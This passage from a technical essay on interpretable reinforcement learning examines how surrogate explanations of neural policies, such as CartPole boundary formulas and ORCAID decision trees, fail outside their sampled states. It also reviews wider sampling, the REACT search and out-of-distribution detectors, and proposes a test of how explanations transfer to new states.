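Far from the demonstrations, the policy's mean returns to zero and its variance to a constant. A tanh function then turns this into a nearly uniform choice between $-1$ and 1. This behavior is exact only with infinitely many features, and Palenicek and colleagues approximate it with a finite number of random periodic functions. They also apply these functions to the output of an ordinary network, so distance is measured between learned features. Presumably an unfamiliar state could still produce features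 like those from the demonstrations, and so a confident action.

The change was meant to speed up learning, and on simulated manipulation tasks it led to more improvement outside the demonstrations than standard networks did. It would also help with explanation. A two-action policy of this kind would choose each action half the time when far from its data, so the rule "$x > 0$" would match it only 50% of the time, as it does with $g$ in the limit, but a user could see from the even probabilities that the rule no longer applied. The operator would lose that signal by switching off the randomness and always using the mean, because the robot would then apply an action of zero.

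Work on classifiers had the same aim. Hein and colleagues showed that networks built from bell-shaped functions around the training points give uniform predictions far from those points, because every score falls to zero. For ReLU networks, they tried penalising confidence on noise images during training. The median factor by which an input had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the digit network, but stayed at 9.9 for one of the colour-image networks.

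*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) extends Bayesian networks, which treat their weights as uncertain. In these networks, the mean score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance $\alpha$, so confidence levels off below 1 but may stay high. The paper adds a random function whose variance grows as $\alpha^3$, so the standard deviation outgrows the mean and the probabilities become uniform. This function can be added after training and doesn't change the mean score, so with two actions, the likelier one stays the same. In the example, this would bring the policy's confidence at $x = 10$ closer to 50%, but the likelier action would still be 0 and the rule would still give 1.

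### The CartPole formula at $x = -10$

The boundary formula that Li and colleagues derived from Shapley vectors for their DQN agent can be extended in the same way. For a stationary cart 10 units left of centre with an upright, motionless pole,

$$f_{01} = -0.5 \times (-10) - 0.018 = 4.982.$$

The result is positive, so the formula gives a push to the left, further from the centre. It would give a push to the right only if the pole were swinging right at more than 4.98 radians per second. The pole's angle makes almost no difference, since a lean of 12 degrees changes the result by 0.23.

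An outward push can be the right first move near the centre, but at $-10$ the formula would keep pushing outward until the pole fell. By Gymnasium's equations of motion, about nine pushes to the left tip the pole past 12 degrees. It is then swinging at less than 3 radians per second, so the formula would still be giving "left". The formula earned the maximum return in ordinary episodes, but on a track long enough to allow this starting position, it would fail within a fifth of a second.

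A second formula does not help. The formula that Qian and colleagues fitted to their own CartPole DQN agent multiplies the cart's position by 1.48, its velocity by 1.26, the pole's angle by 3.97 and its angular velocity by 2.62, then adds a constant of 0.594. The signs of these weights are reversed from Li's, so a negative value presumably means left. At $x = -10$ it gives $-14.2$, also a push to the left. But for a stationary cart at $x = -0.2$ with an upright pole, Li's formula gives left and Qian's gives right. The two agree at $x = -10$ because the position term outweighs the others that far out, and it favors left in both formulas.

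Neither formula is evidence of what its network would do there. If Li's agent had ReLU units, it must always choose the same action once it is far enough to the left, but that could be either action, and $-10$ may not be far enough. The formula is based on states within about 2.4 units of the centre, which cannot show whether the network would push left at $-10$ too.

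## Whether wider sampling closes the gap

Anyone who can run the network on a cart at $x = -10$ can see what it does, add such states to the sample, and fit the formula again. How much this helps depends on how much of the new state space the sample covers and whether the new formula is still short enough to read.

### How wrong an old explanation can be

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with its policy in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the agent visits. Conditions then change, and a share $q$ of the states the agent now meets lie outside the sampled range. Each of the others is at most $C$ times as likely as before. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the old and new probabilities, $R$ for the sampled range and $E$ for the set of states where surrogate and policy disagree. Then

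$$Q(E) = Q(E \cap R) + Q(E \setminus R) \le C\,P(E \cap R) + q = C\varepsilon + q.$$

Suppose the old error is 1%, new states make up 30% of those visited, and the familiar states occur in the same proportions relative to each other as before. Each familiar state is then 0.7 times as likely as before, so $C = 0.7$ and the familiar states contribute exactly 0.7% error. The new states contribute between 0 and 30%. The total error is therefore between 0.7% and 30.7%, and the old data cannot narrow that interval.

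The factor $C$ can raise the surrogate's error even when the agent visits no new states ($q = 0$). If a steady wind makes the agent spend ten times as long in the states where the surrogate is wrong, an error of 1% becomes 10%.

Estimating where the true figure lies in the interval takes fairly little work. One way is to draw 1,000 of the new states at random and run both the network and the surrogate on them. If the two disagree in 100, the error there is about 10%, give or take 2 percentage points, and the total is about $0.7 + 3 = 3.7\%$. The calculation is the same for 4 features as for 17, because it estimates a single proportion. Repairing the surrogate is harder because the sample must then be good enough to locate the network's boundaries as well as estimate the error rate.

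### Which states each method adds

DAgger records the network's action in the states that the surrogate reaches, which corrects mistakes that accumulate over an episode. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID without DAgger, the surrogate's share of the network's return fell from 90% to 72% on Swimmer but stayed at 92% on Pendulum, a simpler task. But the surrogate runs in the ordinary task, so DAgger adds only states that the task allows, which in CartPole never include a pole at 0.3 radians.

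ORCAID's noise can push samples only slightly past such limits. On five of the nine tasks, its standard deviation was 0.15 of a feature's range. For CartPole positions from $-2.4$ to 2.4, that would be 0.72 units, so a cart at $-10$ would be more than ten standard deviations beyond the edge. The researchers used less noise on the hardest tasks, only 0.02 for Hopper and 0.01 for HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah, with 17 features, has the most unvisited space, but its noisy sample stays closest to the visited states.

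A uniform grid covers the whole region within its limits. With 10 values per feature, CartPole's 4 features require $10^4 = 10{,}000$ points, and a computer can query the policy at all of them in moments. HalfCheetah's 17 features require $10^{17}$ points, which would take about 3,200 years at a million queries per second. ORCAID's initial sample for HalfCheetah had 40,000 points. Even the CartPole grid is coarse. Its ten pole angles, spread over the declared range, are 0.093 radians apart, and six of them are beyond the angle at which the episode ends. Only two are within 0.05 radians of upright, where a good agent spends most of its time.

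Random points avoid the rigid spacing but thin out just as fast, so ORCAID concentrates on frequently visited states and their surroundings instead of sampling the whole space. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues consider these the relevant states for performing the task. This is reasonable for a surrogate that will run in the same task, but different states may become relevant if the task changes.

### Searching for revealing starting states

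Instead of covering the space, one can search it for places where the agent behaves unusually. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, used an evolutionary algorithm to find starting states that lead to varied episodes. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 10 starting states at random, encode each as a string of bits, and run the policy from each.
2. Score each episode by how much it differs from the others.
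3. Create new starting states by combining the bit strings of high-scoring ones and by flipping single bits, then run and score these too.
4. Keep the 10 best and repeat for 40 generations.

The score of an episode $\tau$ is

$$\text{fitness}(\tau) = D(\tau) + \min_{t \ne \tau} \bigl\| (v(\tau), p(\tau)) - (v(t), p(t)) \bigr\|,$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the distance between its path and the nearest other path, $v$ is the share of positions it visits and $p$ is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. Altmann and colleagues say they want episodes in which the policy is unsure, but the formula rewards an unusual level of certainty, whether high or low.

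The researchers first tried REACT on an agent that had learned to cross an empty grid from one fixed starting cell. The agent mostly earned high returns from random starts. Its returns varied more widely from REACT's starts, and from some of them it never reached the target. On FetchReach, where a robot arm moves its gripper to a target, random starts showed no informative difference between policies trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. With REACT's starts, the longer-trained policies had more variable returns and a lower median, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

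Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the results with a score they call fidelity, which is the average distance of an episode's return from the mean return, with longer episodes counting for more. "Spread" is a better name here, because the score does not measure agreement between a surrogate and a policy. They also ran a search that maximised spread directly. The figures are approximate.

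| Task and training | Random starts | REACT | Direct search for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, 35,000 steps | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 steps | 1.5 | above 2 | below 0.3 |
| FetchReach, 50,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| FetchReach, 100,000 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| FetchReach, 150,000 steps | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT helped most with half-trained policies. The fully trained FetchReach policy succeeded from almost everywhere, so there was little left to find, although REACT's paths still covered more of the workspace.

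The grids are too small to show that the search is necessary. They have at most 81 possible starting cells, so trying every cell would take fewer runs than the search, which needs about 530 for 40 generations under the published settings. The search could still be useful for choosing ten episodes for a person to watch. FetchReach is a fairer test because the 2025 encoding allows $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, starting positions for the gripper.

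REACT produces episodes for people to watch and does not fit a surrogate or locate a boundary. Its episodes could be added to a surrogate's training data, since they contain the network's actions in unusual states. More directly, the same algorithm could use the share of steps on which the surrogate and the network disagree as its fitness. It would then search for states where the explanation is wrong, which are not necessarily those where the agent behaves strangely.

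### Flagging unfamiliar states

If the sample cannot reach every new state, software could at least warn the user when a state is unfamiliar. An early proposal was to use the policy's own uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, calculated the entropy of the action probabilities,

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

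which is zero when the policy is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. They reasoned that training makes a policy decisive in the states it sees, so high entropy should indicate a state it has not seen.

Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and tested whether entropy could distinguish those levels from new ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fully trained policies had a median AUC of 0.63, below all three standard detectors (0.65 to 0.69). After only their first training update, the same networks had scored 0.74. The researchers suggest that early training produces general visual features, which later training replaces with features useful for earning reward.

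Hein and colleagues' result about ReLU networks gives another reason for doubt, because a policy's confidence usually approaches 100% far from its data. In the one-feature example from the previous section, the entropy is 0.37 at $x = 2$, inside the sampled range, and 0.09 at $x = 10$, where the rule is wrong. An entropy alarm would therefore give a weaker warning at $x = 10$ than at $x = 2$, as if $x = 10$ were the more familiar state. Its warning would be strongest at the decision boundary, $x = 0$, because the two actions are equally likely there.

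Newer detectors compare what the agent observes with records of normal operation. One kind, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then scores how wrong its predictions are. Another kind looks for unusual patterns over a short window of time. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) does this with only two numbers per feature, the window's mean and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. It needed about 600 times less computation than a predecessor that used 794 statistics per feature, and was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. But it treats each feature separately, so it would presumably miss a new combination of features that each look normal.

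In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a LunarLander agent. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through new episodes. For seven of these faults, the table gives the best detector's AUC and the share of normal states it would flag if set to catch 95% of faulty states.

| Fault | AUC | False alarms |
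|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Some features shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| All movements exaggerated | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine stuck on one setting | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 0.869 | 49% |
| Observations delayed | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

Someone using an explanation need not worry equally about all of these. A delayed observation is still a familiar input, so the explanation can be right about the action the network chooses for it, even if the lander crashes. Shuffled features matter more because they combine familiar values in ways the network has not visited. The near-perfect detection score for shuffling is encouraging but probably too optimistic, since shuffling also makes the values jump from one step to the next. A new combination that developed smoothly would be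 harder to detect.

PEDM had the best average AUC (0.874) but was slow to raise an alarm. Its threshold was so high that it took 272 steps on average, out of a possible 334, whereas a detector based on time windows took 49.

Suppose again that 30% of states are new and the old error is 1%. If a detector catches 95% of the new states, the undetected ones make up 1.5% of all states. At PEDM's average false-alarm rate of 38%, the detector also rejects many familiar states, so the user gets an explanation in only about 45% of cases. By the bound, those explanations are wrong at most 5% of the time, compared with at most 30.7% without a detector.

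### What wider coverage costs in size

In the one-feature example, the policy chooses action 1 only between 0 and 6. A sample from $-10$ to 10 would reveal the boundary at 6. With one extra condition, the rule would become "action 1 if $0 < x < 6$", which would be right everywhere.

If the surrogate cannot grow, wider sampling can make it less accurate in the states the agent usually visits. Suppose the surrogate can have only one threshold and the sample runs evenly from $-10$ to 20. The old rule, "action 1 if $x > 0$", is now wrong on 14 of the 30 units. Always choosing action 0 is wrong on only 6, so a fitting program would select that rule instead. But the agent spends its time between $-2$ and 2, where the old rule was always right and the new one is wrong on half the range. Anyone who widens a sample therefore has to let the surrogate grow or give the familiar states extra weight.

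In ORCAID's results, surrogates grow quickly even within the usual range. Size is again the number of coefficients and conditions. Error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the network's on test data, in thousandths, and return is a percentage of the network's return. LunarLander is the version with continuous actions.

| Tree depth | LunarLander: size | Error | Return | HalfCheetah: size | Error | Return |
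|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 102 | 38% | 101 | 93 | 18% |
| 2 | 63 | 88 | 49% | 219 | 82 | 32% |
| 3 | 141 | 77 | 72% | 478 | 72 | 50% |
| 4 | 316 | 71 | 90% | 1,011 | 63 | 60% |
| 5 | 625 | 67 | 92% | 2,019 | 56 | 75% |

Each extra level roughly doubles the surrogate's size and removes between 6% and 14% of the remaining error. At depth 5, the HalfCheetah surrogate has more than 2,000 numbers and conditions and still loses a quarter of the return, so it has no spare capacity to fit more states. MountainCar is much easier. Its surrogates level off at a size of about 30 and achieve 98% of the network's return.

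Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also varied the width of the noise. On Pendulum, at a depth of 3, tripling the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the surrogate's size from 50 to 59 and its return from 90% to 92%. On Swimmer, at a depth of 2, the size rose from 58 to 62 and the return from 89% to 90%. So a modestly wider sample added little to the size and did not lower the return. These comparisons do not include the surrogates' error in the added states, so we can't tell how much the extra size improved coverage. Cohan and colleagues' counts of linear regions in locomotion networks suggest that a much wider range could need many more regions.

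One way to protect readability is to leave the short explanation as it is and write a separate one for the new range. A person who only deals with ordinary operation can then ignore the longer explanation.

### A test of transfer

None of this shows how well an existing explanation carries over to new states. An experiment could measure that directly:

1. Freeze the policy and the explanation, along with any constants that rescale the inputs.
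2. Declare the extension before sampling it, including which features change, over what range, and how likely each new state is. Wider values and new combinations of old values should count as separate extensions.
3. Draw fresh states inside and outside the sampled range, and compare the explanation's action with the network's in each. Report the two fidelities separately, next to the score of a rule that always gives the network's most common action.
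4. Run the network and the surrogate from the same starting states, some inside the range and some outside, and report all four average returns.

The baseline in step 3 guards against trivial success, as with the MsPacman agent that repeated one action throughout. For CartPole, the extension might be cart positions from 2.4 to 10 units on either side of the centre. Testing fidelity only requires querying the network, but measuring returns requires a longer track. The test does not apply to extensions that add an input, because the network would have to be replaced.

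Separate figures let readers work out the fidelity for their own circumstances. If the familiar states keep their old proportions,

$$F = (1-q)\,F_{\text{in}} + q\,F_{\text{out}}.$$

With $F_{\text{in}} = 99\%$ and $F_{\text{out}} = 60\%$, an operator who expects 5% of states to be new can expect about 97% agreement overall, and one who expects half to be new can expect 79.5%. A few hundred states are enough for a useful result. If the explanation and the policy agree on all 300 states drawn at random from the extension, the error under the declared distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence.

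Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test on their bracket networks, comparing simplified and original models on familiar and unfamiliar strings. The published experiments on policies cover parts of the test. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured both error and return, but only in the ordinary tasks. Altmann and colleagues changed the starting states but had no surrogate to check, and Delfosse and colleagues altered the game of Pong but compared only scores. None of the policy-surrogate studies described earlier reports all four steps, though others may.
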